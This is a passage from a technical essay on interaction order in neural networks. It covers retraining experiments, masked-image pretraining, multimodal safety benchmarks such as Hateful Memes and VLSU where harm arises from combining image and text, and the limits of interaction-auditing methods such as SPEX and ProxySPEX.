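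The remaining possibilities are that networks do not learn middle-order interactions through ordinary training or that the tasks do not need them. The molecule networks of Wu and colleagues did learn them through ordinary training, so any difficulty is not general. For image classifiers, the most direct evidence comes from networks retrained to have stronger or weaker interactions at chosen orders.

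### Two losses that change the order profile

In 2021, Deng and colleagues added terms to the training loss that raise or lower interactions over a range of context orders. For each training image, the program draws a random set S₁ containing a fraction r₁ of the patches, and a larger set S₂ that contains S₁ and makes up a fraction r₂. It runs the network on both masked images and computes

Δu(r₁,r₂) = v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) v(S₁)

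Here v is the raw score of one class, and the program computes Δu for every class. Suppose the score is 0 when every patch is masked and 3 when 30% are visible. If each patch added the same amount, the score would be 7 with 70% visible, and Δu(0.3, 0.7) would be 7 − (7/3) × 3 = 0. If the score with 70% visible is 10 instead, Δu is 3. Apart from a constant that depends on v(∅), Δu therefore measures how much the score exceeds proportional growth, and any such excess requires interactions.

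Averaged over the random sets, Δu is a weighted sum of the same pairwise interactions I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) that make up v(N), but with different weights:

- (r₂/r₁ − 1)(m+1) / (n(n−1)) for m up to r₁n − 2
- (r₂n − m − 1) / (n(n−1)) for m from there up to r₂n − 2
- zero for larger m

The weights form a triangle, rising to a peak near r₁n and then falling to zero near r₂n. Orders below r₁n therefore carry a fraction r₁/r₂ of the total weight, or 43% for Δu(0.3, 0.7). Deng and colleagues nevertheless found that their losses mainly changed the orders between r₁n and r₂n.

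The encouraging loss, L⁺, converts the Δu values of all classes into probabilities and applies cross-entropy loss, which trains the network to classify the image from Δu alone. The suppressing loss, L⁻, pushes the same probabilities towards being equal, so that Δu carries no information about the class. The total loss is the ordinary classification loss plus L⁺ and L⁻, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂.

Deng and colleagues trained three kinds of network to compare with normal ones. *Middle-order* networks used L⁺(0.3, 0.7), *low-order* networks used L⁻(0.7, 1), and *high-order* networks used L⁻(0, 0.5). When r₁ is zero, the formula would divide by zero, so they set Δu to v(S₂) − v(∅).

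The J(m) curves changed as intended. Middle-order networks had a peak between 0.3n and 0.7n instead of a dip, and larger values of λ₁ raised J(m) further in the target range. An AlexNet trained with both L⁺(0.2, 0.4) and L⁺(0.6, 0.8) had two peaks. Training took about three times as long, for example 1.36 hours instead of 0.46 for an AlexNet on CIFAR-10.

These results don't fit the gradient argument well. We can recalculate the learning strength F(m) for Δu by replacing the old weights with the new ones. With n′ = 12 and sets of four and eight variables, the learning strength relative to order 0 is 0.37 at order 3 and 0.13 at order 5. The formula therefore implies that L⁺ and the ordinary loss used with it should both mainly strengthen the lowest orders, but in the experiment gradient descent strengthened the middle orders.

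### Accuracy barely depends on the order profile

The table gives test accuracy in percent from the 2021 paper.

| Network type | CIFAR-10: AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | Tiny-ImageNet: AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.52 | 90.50 | 90.61 | 56.00 | 56.16 | 52.56 |
| Low-order | 86.97 | 89.99 | 89.74 | 58.68 | 55.60 | 55.04 |
| Middle-order | 86.65 | 90.29 | 90.03 | 53.88 | 55.84 | 53.36 |
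| High-order | 88.68 | 90.84 | 90.79 | 56.12 | 55.36 | 53.28 |

Raising the middle orders changed accuracy by between −2.1 and +0.8 percentage points, with an average of −0.7. Some of this is noise, because the Tiny-ImageNet networks used only 50 of the 200 classes, which leaves about 2,500 test images and a sampling error of about one point for each figure. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 test images, the error is about 0.3 points, so AlexNet's loss of 1.9 points is probably more than sampling error. The paper gives one figure per setting, without the spread across repeated training runs.

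These networks suggest that middle-order interactions can be learned, since gradient descent produced classifiers that encoded them strongly and had almost normal accuracy. Adding these interactions brought no consistent gain, so there is little reason to think that their absence limited the normal networks. Deng and colleagues concluded in 2021 that networks do not need to encode low- and high-order interactions to classify well, and the same table supports that conclusion for middle orders. Their 2025 paper still calls middle-order interactions "intrinsically difficult to learn", which is hard to reconcile with how readily L⁺ produced them.

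Similar accuracies can hide other differences. In 2025, Deng and colleagues reported the training loss and the gap between training and test loss for these AlexNets:

| Network type | CIFAR-10: training loss | Gap | Tiny-ImageNet: training loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 0.093 | 0.384 | 0.188 | 1.66 |
| Normal | 0.004 | 0.580 | 0.016 | 2.76 |
| High-order | 0.004 | 0.761 | 0.027 | 2.88 |

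The paper gives no such figures for middle-order networks. It rates their fitting and generalization as medium, based on training curves for tabular data. It also ranks high-order networks above normal ones at fitting the training set, but their training loss here is the same as that of normal networks on CIFAR-10 and higher on Tiny-ImageNet.

The low-order networks' small gap may have little to do with interaction order. With r₂ = 1, S₂ is the complete image, and L⁻(0.7, 1) is lowest when masking 30% of the patches shrinks the differences between class scores to 70% of their values on the complete image. The network must therefore still recognise images with many patches missing. Engineers often erase random regions of training images to reduce overfitting, and L⁻(0.7, 1) may have the same effect.

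### Accuracy under attack

The order profile matters much more when someone tampers with the input. Deng and colleagues attacked networks trained on the census table with projected gradient descent, a method that repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that raises the loss. It could change each column by up to 0.6 in total. The five-layer networks then had the following accuracies:

- low-order: 42.40%
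- normal: 38.22%
- middle-order: 15.93%
- high-order: 7.31%

The ranking was the same for eight-layer networks, with 44.65%, 39.33%, 18.10% and 2.02%. The differences were smaller on the television data, where the five-layer results ranged from 29.76% to 22.00%. The 2025 paper describes middle-order and normal networks as lying between the extremes. On the census data, though, the middle-order networks were much closer to the high-order ones, and strengthening middle-order interactions cut the normal network's accuracy under attack by more than half.

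The networks' training differed in more than the target range of orders. The low- and middle-order networks used loss weights of 10, and the high-order ones used weights of 1. The low-order and high-order networks each combined L⁺ with L⁻, whereas the middle-order ones used L⁺ alone. Some of the middle-order networks' fragility may therefore come from the strength of the extra loss. L⁺ may also cause fragility directly, because it rewards a score that accelerates as more columns appear, and a steeper score gives an attacker more to gain from each small change.

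### Training on the inputs that the measure uses

The strongest reason for doubt is that L⁺ and L⁻ train the network on masked inputs, and J(m) is also calculated from its outputs on masked inputs. A change in J(m) may therefore show only that the network has learned how to respond to grey patches.

A network's score on the complete input enters J(m) only at the highest order, n−2. The network's interactions at every lower order could therefore change without changing its output on a complete image, so ordinary test accuracy does not directly limit them.

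For example, suppose a network can recognise an object from 30% of the patches and has also learned to count grey patches. It gives the correct class a score of e on a complete image and multiplies this score by g(k) when k patches are visible. Like the masking bias in the first section, this gives every pair an interaction wherever g curves. If g is 0 up to 30% visibility and then rises smoothly to 1 at 70%, Δu(0.3, 0.7) equals e, and L⁺ is satisfied. The network has strong middle-order interactions but has learned no new relation between parts of the object. Nobody has shown that the retrained networks work this way, but such a shortcut would explain why their accuracy barely changed.

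The same problem affects a test Deng and colleagues used to show that high-order networks encode more of an object's structure. They compared accuracy on images with randomly scattered masked patches and on images with only the centre visible. Accuracy was higher on the centred images than on the randomly masked ones by a wider margin in high-order networks than in normal networks. But L⁻(0, 0.5) trains a network to give no information about the class when a random half of the patches is visible. Poor accuracy on randomly masked images follows from that training, whether or not the network has learned anything about structure.

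If a network trained with grey patches still had strong middle orders when measured with blurred patches or pieces of other images, familiarity with grey could not be the explanation. The 12-column table would be an even better test. Its masked columns contain zeros, which also occur in real rows, so every masked input is an ordinary input with a known correct answer.

### Pretraining on masked images

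Two other designs aim to strengthen middle orders without L⁺, and both improve accuracy. One uses masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden patches of unlabelled images before it learns to classify. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that this pretraining works because it teaches middle-order interactions.

They first compared networks trained with and without this pretraining on 100 ImageNet classes, dividing each image into 196 patches. Pretraining strengthened interactions of order about 0.05n to 0.5n in a small vision transformer and about 0.1n to 0.55n in a ResNet-50. Deng and colleagues call part of the transformer's range low order.

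Their own method, A²MIM, hides 60% of each image and fills the gaps with the image's average colour. It adds a learned marker for the missing patches partway through the network, where features combine information from a wider area. It also compares the spatial frequencies of the reconstruction and the original, meaning how quickly brightness varies across each image, and gives more weight to the frequencies with the largest errors. The reasoning is that medium frequencies correspond to middle-order interactions.

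That correspondence does not hold in general. A classifier could compute the strength of one medium-frequency pattern as a weighted sum of pixels and use that sum as its log odds. Because this score is additive, it has no interactions of any order.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet after training with labels. A²MIM builds on SimMIM, an earlier masked-image method. SparK, a method for convolutional networks, skips masked regions instead of filling them.

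| Network | No pretraining | SimMIM | A²MIM | SparK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small transformer) | 79.9 | 81.7 | 82.1 | – |
| ViT-B (larger transformer) | 81.8 | 83.8 | 84.2 | – |
| ResNet-50 | 79.8 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 80.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 83.5 | 83.6 | 84.1 | 84.8 |

A²MIM improves on SimMIM by about half a point, but SparK does better on all seven convolutional networks in the comparison. A²MIM's components aimed at middle orders are therefore not necessary for the gain, at least in convolutional networks.

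Li and colleagues also added the components one at a time, using a shorter pretraining run. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 78.2% with SimMIM to 78.4% with average-colour filling, 78.6% with the weighted frequency loss and 78.8% with the relocated marker. The complete method had a higher J(m) than SimMIM between 0.2n and 0.6n, but they didn't measure J(m) after each addition. We therefore don't know whether the components that raised accuracy also strengthened the middle-order interactions.

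The objection about masked inputs applies here too. Pretraining made networks more accurate on images with missing patches, as did random erasing and similar augmentation. A²MIM fills the gaps with an average colour, much as the measurement of J(m) does. SimMIM uses a learned placeholder instead, so familiarity with the average colour cannot explain the stronger middle orders of the small transformer pretrained with it. Familiarity with missing patches still might, because the images used in its pretraining had most of their patches missing.

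### An architecture for middle orders

*MogaNet* instead changes the network. Its main block runs three convolutions with different spacings between the pixels they combine, which the paper treats as detectors of low-, middle- and high-order interactions. A gate then multiplies the result by a second set of features, so the network can strengthen or suppress each feature. Another module redistributes information between channels, the separate feature maps within a layer.

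A convolution's spacing determines how far apart the pixels it combines can be, but context order does not measure distance. A lone pair of patches has the same flat J(m) curve whether the patches are adjacent or in opposite corners.

The small version of MogaNet reaches 83.4% on ImageNet with 25 million parameters. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with 29 million, reaches 82.1%. A baseline without MogaNet's special modules scores 82.2%, so together they add 1.2 points. Removing one part at a time from the full network gives:

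| Part removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gated block | 82.7 |
| Channel module | 82.9 |
| Parallel convolutions | 83.1 |
| Module that separates local features from the image-wide average | 83.2 |

The parallel convolutions, the part designed most directly around interaction order, account for only 0.3 points. In a smaller network, the best division of channels among the three spacings gave 77.8%, compared with 77.5% with no channels at the middle spacing and 77.4% with a single ordinary convolution.

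*MogaNet* shows J(m) for the baseline, the baseline with the gated block, and the baseline with both the gated block and the channel module. Middle-order strength and accuracy both rise as the modules are added. However, the comparison covers only three networks, and the number of parameters also rises, from 23 to 25 million. The paper says only that the design's efficiency is "probably" due to middle-order interactions.

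The retrained networks of Deng and colleagues make that explanation less likely. L⁺ raised the middle orders directly but lowered accuracy slightly on average, so stronger middle orders are not enough to produce a gain. Those were older networks on smaller images, and the same interactions might be more useful in a modern design. One could test this by training the MogaNet baseline with L⁺ until its J(m) curve matched the full network's, and training the full network with L⁻ until its curve matched the baseline's. If the full network kept its 1.2-point advantage after this swap, the advantage would come from its modules, and the middle orders would be a side effect of the design.

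## Safety-relevant concepts that depend on combinations

Deng and colleagues found that changing the strength of middle-order interactions barely affected how accurately their networks classified photographs. Some judgements that matter for safety depend more clearly on combinations, because they concern inputs whose parts are harmless separately but harmful together. The best-known test of such judgements is *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), for which Kiela, Firooz and colleagues at Facebook built 10,000 memes, each an image with a caption.

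One of their illustrations is a photograph of a skunk captioned "love the way you smell today". Neither the image nor the caption is insulting alone. To stop classifiers from relying on just one of them, the researchers added *benign confounders*, which are harmless memes made by changing a hateful meme's image or caption as little as possible. For example, roses could replace the skunk, or the caption could become "skunks have a very particular smell". In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only when the image and caption are combined, 10% contain a part that is hateful by itself, 40% are confounders and 10% are other harmless memes.

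| Classifier | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| People with a few hours' training | 84.7% |
| Best network, pretrained on captioned images | 69.5% |
| Average of an image network's score and a text network's score | 63.2% |
| Text only | 62.8% |
| Image only | 52.7% |

Guessing would score 50%. The averaging model has no interaction between image and caption on the scale of the scores it averages, and it scored barely higher than the text-only model. The best network's extra six points probably come partly from such interactions, although its pretraining also differed.

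### What the confounders can show

A classifier that reads only one part fails on confounders, but one that reads both parts can classify them correctly without computing an interaction. Suppose the log odds of "hateful" start at −6 and rise by 4 for the skunk image and by 4 for the caption about smell. The hateful meme then scores +2, and each confounder, which has only one of the two, scores −2. The classifier gets all three right with purely additive log odds.

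Swapping the captions of two hateful memes is a stricter test. Kiela and colleagues' other illustration puts "look how many people love you" on a picture of a tumbleweed. If the two memes swap captions, both lose their point and are arguably harmless. With an additive score, the scores of the two original memes add up to the same total as those of the two swapped memes, so the score cannot be positive for both originals and negative for both swaps. A classifier that gets all four right must therefore have an interaction between image and caption, whichever scale we use.

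Overall accuracy is also a weak guide. Only 20% of the test memes are harmless ones that share a caption with a hateful meme, so a classifier that ignored the images could in principle reach 80% by judging all the other memes correctly from their text. No text-only network has come close to doing this.

### Progress since 2020

The dataset contained shortcuts. *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech* (2020), which describes the winning entry in Facebook's competition, reports that certain rules almost determined the labels of some test memes, and that adding those memes to the training set greatly improved the results.

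By September 2026, a fairly small model had almost reached the human score. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text as input. Its accuracy was 63.4% without special training and 75.6% after training on the labels. Accuracy rose to 81.9% when the researchers first trained it on background knowledge about each training meme, and to 83.5% after further training on the memes it classified with the least confidence.

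General-purpose models do less well without such training. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, report a macro-F1 of 71.7 for GPT-5.5. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and weights both classes equally. Newer OpenAI models may do better.

The same study examined 1,050 pairs, each made up of a hateful meme and a confounder with the same caption but a different image. Before training, models judged both memes in a pair correctly at most 25% of the time, the rate expected from tossing a coin for each meme. This is little evidence that the models combined image and text, even those whose overall scores were well above chance.

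### Which concepts are interactions?

The table classifies examples by set order and by whether one part alone helps predict the answer. The last three are illustrations without measured results.

| Concept | Set order | Hint from one part |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful image and caption | 2 | Some, since text alone scores 62.8% |
| View from a rooftop with text about "exploring new worlds" | 2 | Little, since researchers screened both parts |
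| Separate images of pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down | 2 or 3 | Some, from the pills and bottle |
| Release of a medical record that requires consent, a treating doctor and a relevant purpose | 3 | Yes, each condition makes permission likelier |
| Access only to files from one's own department | 2 | None, if staff and files are spread evenly |
| Two medicines that are safe separately but dangerous together | 2 | Yes, each makes the dangerous pair likelier |

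The medical-record rule is an AND of three conditions. If each holds independently in half of all requests, one request in eight qualifies overall, and one in four qualifies among requests with consent. A network can therefore learn something from each condition alone, much as the early terms of a staircase function help it find the later ones.

The strength of this hint depends on which refused requests are chosen. If they are all near misses, each lacking exactly one of the three conditions, consent is present in every permitted request and in two-thirds of the refused ones. With ten conditions, that share rises to nine-tenths, so the hint is weaker but still there.

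The department rule depends on whether two things match, so no single condition gives the network such a hint. With two possible departments, the rule is the parity of two bits. Its set order is lower than that of the medical-record rule, but it lacks that hint, so we can't tell from set order alone which rule is harder to learn.

Set order also depends on what we count as one input variable. Suppose a patient writes two sentences, each naming a different medicine, and the two medicines are dangerous together. If each sentence is one variable, recognizing the danger requires an interaction of order 2. If each word is a variable, the order is still 2 when the two names are enough to recognize the danger, but it is 5 when three more words are needed to establish who takes the medicines and when.

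The AND interaction between two sentences is the sum of the AND interactions of all sets of their words that include at least one word from each sentence. Merging words into sentences can lower the order of a concept but never raise it. It also narrows the range of possible context orders. Forty words allow orders from 0 to 38, with a middle at 19, while two sentences allow only order 0, so there is no middle.

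Memes raise the same problem because the caption is usually part of the picture. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) found that an image-only version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, did much better than a text-only version, probably because CLIP can read the caption in the image. If the whole picture is treated as one variable, hatefulness has a set order of 1.

### Harmless parts, harmful whole

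The rooftop example comes from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), which introduced the SIUO benchmark. The example's image and text are each harmless, but together they can suggest that the user is considering suicide, so a safe model should express concern instead of giving encouragement. On 167 human-written cases, GPT-4V responded safely 53.3% of the time, and the median for the other 14 models was 23.7%. These models are old, but researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

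SIUO has no matching cases in which one part alone gives the answer, so a low score could reflect poor safety training in general. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of case among its 8,187 pairs of real images and written queries. People rated each image, query and combination as safe, borderline or unsafe. Models classified about 90% of pairs correctly when both parts and the combination were unsafe, but only 20% to 55% when both parts were safe and the combination was unsafe.

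This is the clearest measured gap between the two kinds of case. But a model that called a pair unsafe whenever either part looked unsafe would score 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second. The gap therefore shows how much models rely on single parts, but is weaker evidence of how well they could combine them.

People may also find the second kind harder. In a two-way version of the task over the whole benchmark, people had an F1 score of 91.0, compared with 74.6 for the best models, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The human score is somewhat inflated because it compares each rater with a majority vote that includes their own. The main results don't include a separate human score for pairs that are unsafe only in combination.

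Palaskar and colleagues also report that in 34% of errors on the combination, the model had judged both the image and the text correctly. They take this as evidence that models lack compositional reasoning, but their accuracy figures suggest a weaker conclusion. If mistakes on the image, the text and the combination were unrelated, both parts would be correct in 39% to 58% of these errors, depending on the model. The reported 34% is lower, so a model that misreads a part is more likely to misjudge the combination. Better reading of images and text would probably prevent some of these errors.

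Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CSR-Bench*, separated the effect of combining facts from the effect of using images by giving models the same request either as an image with text or as one written sentence that contained all the information. Twelve of 13 models responded less safely to the image version, and safety fell by an average of about 7 percentage points across all 13. *MSTS* (2025) found a difference in the same direction for two models.

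The models in CSR-Bench responded safely to the written version in only about 40% to 70% of cases, so using an image explains a small part of the failure. In the written version, another model has also done some of the combining for the tested model by merging the two parts into a sentence. If every word is a variable, this easier version may well have a higher set order than the version with an image.

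Newer models do better on harm spread across several images. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested models on image sequences such as pills, a bottle and a man lying down, which together suggest an overdose. On 574 sequences, half of them safe, GPT-5.4 was correct on 84.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 83.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 80.7%. The same models scored between 73% and 84% on two separate sets of single images, so there is no sign here that combinations are much harder for them.

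That comparison is biased in favor of the three models because Lv and colleagues used them to check the labels. A label was accepted automatically when all three agreed, so each model is guaranteed to be correct on those sequences. The single-image sets also contain different material. We don't know whether the harm needs all three images, because Lv and colleagues checked that each image was harmless alone but do not mention checking pairs. Images of pills and an empty bottle might be enough to convey the harm.

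### From weak middle orders to unsafe models

One might conclude from the middle-order bottleneck that networks will learn safety concepts badly. That inference needs four premises:

1. Trained networks represent middle-order interactions weakly.
2. This is also true of the models that make safety judgements.
3. The safety concepts are middle-order interactions.
4. A model with weak interactions at those orders will give wrong answers about the concepts.

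**Weak representation.** J(m) dips at middle context orders in many classifiers, but this is not enough to infer weak representation, because the dip may come from averaging over contexts and some networks have a peak instead.

Deng and colleagues did not measure J(m) in models that take both images and text as input, and none of the safety studies above reports it for such a model. These models may have the same dip, but nobody appears to have checked.

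**Middle-order concepts.** The weakest premise is that these concepts are middle-order interactions. Most of the measured cases have two parts, and with two variables there is no middle context order. Splitting the input into patches and words adds context orders, but a relation between one patch and one word is equally strong at all of them. Even a rule that needs ten particular words out of forty would not be a middle-order interaction. By the formula that connects sets to contexts, any two of those words would have under 0.2% of their full interaction at context order 19, and all of it at order 38.

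As with a majority vote, an additive score can get the medical-record rule exactly right. For example, the log odds of permission could start at −10 and rise by 4 for each condition met. No additive score, however, can get the department rule right. A missing interaction therefore causes errors on rules that depend on a match, but not necessarily on rules that require several conditions to hold.

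The benchmarks do show that models often miss harmful combinations. The bottleneck is simply a poor explanation for it.

### Too few examples, shortcuts, or order?

Suitable training examples are hard to find. For part of SIUO, researchers asked GPT-4o to write harmless-looking queries for 2,000 ordinary images. GPT-4o produced 1,019 queries, but only 102 passed automatic and human checks.

Lv and colleagues raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 70.6% to 91.1% by training it on 2,294 image sequences. This suggests that ordinary training can find such combinations, unlike parities of many bits. However, most of the unsafe sequences consisted of computer-generated images, so if the safe ones came mainly from other sources, the model could have learned to tell the sources apart. Testing it on safe and unsafe sequences from the same image generator would show whether it did.

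The background training used by Xu and colleagues also suggests that models lacked information, since many memes refer to events or people that a model has to know about. But the training material also explained how image and text together conveyed each meme's meaning, so it may have worked partly like the intermediate steps that help networks learn parity.

Even with plenty of examples, a model can learn a shortcut instead of the combination. *VLSBench* (2024) found that simple training on text was enough to do well on several earlier safety tests with images. The text in those tests revealed the answer, so models could do well without learning to combine it with the image.

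Saha and colleagues found similar signs when they tested trained models on other datasets. In their benchmark, MuPHI, each harmful meme has a harmless counterpart with the same image and a different caption. After training on MuPHI's labels, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a macro-F1 of 91.6 on MuPHI but averaged 59.6 on three other meme datasets. A model had written the harmless captions as positive phrases, so their style alone might reveal the label. A text-only classifier trained on MuPHI would show how much of the score comes from caption style.

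Tests by Saha and colleagues also suggest that models sometimes fail to use an ability they have. When six open models were told to describe the image and the text separately before judging the combination, their macro-F1 on MuPHI was on average 17.5 points higher than when they were asked directly. The instruction changed neither the models' parameters nor the order of the concept. It did not help consistently on Hateful Memes, where background knowledge matters more.

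To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to vary the number of parts while holding the examples and the hints constant. They could train the same model on artificial permission rules with two, four or six conditions, using equally many permitted and refused requests. Half of the rules would require every condition to hold, and the other half would depend on whether an even number held. If difficulty rose with the number of conditions for both kinds of rule, order would matter in itself. If it rose much faster for the even-number rules, the lack of hints would be the main cause. None of the benchmarks above makes this comparison.

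No published study appears to have linked a failure on a safety concept to a measured interaction order. Deng and colleagues came closest when they attacked their retrained census networks, but they tested small changes to the input, not a safety concept.

Measuring the interaction between image and text directly would take little work. It requires a model's log odds of "unsafe" for the pair, the image alone, the text alone and a blank input. Palaskar and colleagues already ran several models on the first three, so for models that expose their probabilities, only the blank input is missing. Comparing the interactions in correct and incorrect cases would show whether models miss harmful combinations because the interaction is weak, or because a misread image or text, or a cautious threshold, outweighs it.

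## What an audit of interactions can and cannot find

Checking one suspected interaction, such as the one between a meme's image and its caption, takes four runs of a model. An audit also has to deal with interactions nobody suspected. It can be an *inventory*, which lists the interactions a model uses, or a *gap audit*, which looks for interactions the model should use but doesn't.

Listing the interactions a model has learned requires only the model, but finding the ones it failed to learn also requires a reference, because an interaction the model missed looks the same as one the task doesn't require. The reference can be a second model, a list of rules written by experts, or test cases with a planted rule. A second model may have the same gaps, especially if it learned from similar data. Experts can list only the rules they are able to state. Planted rules show whether a network learns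 rules of that kind, but not which real rules it has missed.

A model's own behaviour on similar inputs can serve as a weaker reference. Zhang and colleagues collected the 100 most frequent salient interactions of a network that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces. On average, these made up 83% of the salient interactions in a photograph. For a network that recognises motorbikes from 3D points, the figure was 69%. A photograph that lacks a usual interaction is therefore worth checking, but this comparison can't reveal a concept that the model lacks on every input.

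### The arithmetic of coverage

Twenty input variables form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. An audit that stops at triples therefore covers 1,350 sets, including the single variables, which is 0.13% of the 1,048,575 non-empty sets.

Computing every AND interaction among n variables exactly takes 2^n runs of the model. At a hundredth of a second per run, 20 variables take about three hours and 40 variables take about 350 years. Computing only the interactions of up to three variables takes 1,351 runs when there are 20 variables, but each of those runs masks at least 17 of them.

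Testing a model on ordinary inputs has a similar problem. If a behaviour appears only when ten independent conditions hold, each with even odds, it appears on average in one random test out of 1,024. An auditor who knows the ten conditions can trigger it with one test, but a thousand random tests have a 38% chance of missing it, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,070 tests.

### When an explainer stops at pairs

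Many explanation methods report only the effects of single features and pairs of features. If the model uses an interaction among three or more features, what these methods report depends on the kind of interaction.

Suppose the score is 1 when three variables are all present and 0 otherwise. The Faith-Banzhaf index fits the best sum of single and pair effects to the outputs on all masked inputs. The conversion formulas in *SPEX* give its report:

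- a constant of +0.125
- −0.25 for each single variable
- +0.5 for each pair

None of these effects is in the model, whose output changes only when all three variables are present. The fit still looks good, with an R² (the share of the output's variation that the reported effects reproduce) of 6/7, or 86%. The reported effects predict 0.875 when all three variables are present and are off by 0.125 on every masked input. Other indices divide the triple's effect differently. The Shapley–Taylor index, for example, assigns +1/3 to each pair and 0 to each single variable.

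If the score is the parity of the three variables, all its weight is at degree 3, so every single and pair effect in the Faith-Banzhaf report is zero and R² is 0.

For an AND of s variables, single and pair effects account for a share (s + C(s,2)) / (2^s − 1) of the variation. This share falls from 86% for three variables to 33% for six and 5% for ten. If the large interaction accounts for most of the variation, the auditor can therefore tell from a low R² that something is missing. If it is one rule among many, R² can fall too little for the auditor to notice.

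### Searching many variables for a few strong interactions

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) searches inputs of up to about a thousand variables without listing every combination. It assumes that only a few parities have large coefficients in the expansion of the masked scores, and that these parities involve few variables. The search has three steps.

The program chooses 256 masks with a particular algebraic structure and runs the model on each. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 sums of coefficients, called buckets. The coefficient of every possible set falls into exactly one bucket. If large coefficients are rare, many buckets contain only one large coefficient. The program repeats this with three different random groupings.

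A bucket's value doesn't show which set the large coefficient belongs to, so the program reruns the masks with a chosen group of variables switched between kept and masked. A set's coefficient changes sign if an odd number of its members are in that group. Repeating this with several groups gives a pattern of sign changes that identifies the set. The groups come from an error-correcting code, so the program can still identify the set when a few signs are wrong.

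When the program finds a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the matching buckets in all three groupings. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its bucket. The program repeats these steps until it finds no more coefficients.

The main experiments in *SPEX* used 27,648 runs for inputs of 37 to 92 variables and 43,008 for inputs of 974 to 1,992. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The method is wasteful for small inputs. With 14 variables, the same settings require 21,504 runs, which is more than the 16,384 possible masks.

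The table gives the average R² on random masks. Of the two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA requires facts from several articles, and DROP requires operations such as counting or sorting. LIME estimates only the effects of single features. The last column shows Faith-Banzhaf limited to pairs, where it was feasible to compute.

| Input | SPEX | LIME | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
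| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | – |

SPEX always does better than single effects, but on the longer inputs it leaves between 29% and 45% of the variation unexplained. On HotpotQA questions with 32 to 63 sentences, it does no better than pairs.

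*ProxySPEX* reduces the number of runs by about a factor of ten. It runs the model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs, fitting each small decision tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. A formula converts the trees into parity coefficients, and the program keeps the largest. About 200 are usually enough to match the full set. With 100 variables, the experiments used budgets of about 1,300 to 5,300 runs.

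The method relies on interactions being hierarchical, meaning that if a set of variables has a large coefficient, its subsets do too. In the two tasks examined, over 80% of the subsets made by dropping one variable from such a set also had coefficients among the largest. This is weaker evidence about the model's reasoning than it seems, because a single AND interaction has equally large coefficients on all its subsets, even if the model doesn't use the smaller ones.

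A successor, ProxySHAP, extracts interactions from the trees much faster. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tested it on 54 datasets and found lower errors than with ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. They could compare the estimates with exact values for inputs with up to 25 variables.

ProxySHAP can also estimate what the trees missed and add it as a correction. For interactions of k variables in an input of n variables, the variance of this correction grows in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 variables. For larger inputs, the number of runs should be far above n^(k−1). With 100 variables, that means far more than 10,000 runs for interactions of three variables and far more than 100 million for interactions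 of five.

### What these searches tend to miss

SPEX is certain to identify a set only if the number of members plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. A set of five therefore needs a signature with no wrong signs, and SPEX is not guaranteed to find a set of six. The limit can be raised, but this requires more runs. *SPEX* justifies the limit by noting that most sets have fewer than five members, but a search with this limit would seldom find larger ones.

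A high R² does not rule out large sets either. Suppose a classifier's log odds jump by 6 when ten particular words are all present. This happens in about one in 1,024 random masks, so it adds only about 0.035 to the variance of the score. If the rest of the score has a standard deviation of 2, a search that misses the rule loses less than one percentage point of R², even though the rule could reverse the decision on the intact input.

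A decision tree chooses one variable at a time, looking for the split that most improves its predictions. For a parity of five variables, no split helps until the fifth. *ProxySPEX* reports that the trees did poorly on artificial functions made of ten random parities of five variables each, with no smaller terms. Gradient descent also has trouble finding such isolated parities, for much the same reason. So when a ProxySPEX audit finds no such parity, the auditor can't tell whether the network failed to learn one or the trees failed to detect it.

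An audit that uses random masks can miss interactions that depend on context. The masks keep each variable with a probability of one half, so with 1,000 words, nearly every mask keeps between 45% and 55% of the text. The coefficient SPEX estimates for a pair is a quarter of the pair's average interaction over such contexts, so it reflects almost only the middle context orders. As with J(m), effects of opposite sign in different contexts cancel, and the variation appears instead in the coefficients of larger sets that contain the pair. A search for a few large coefficients will miss this variation if it is spread over many small ones.

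The R² values have the same limitation. They measure how well the list predicts the model's output on half-masked text, but most auditors want to know what happens with complete text.

### Deciding whether an interaction is sound

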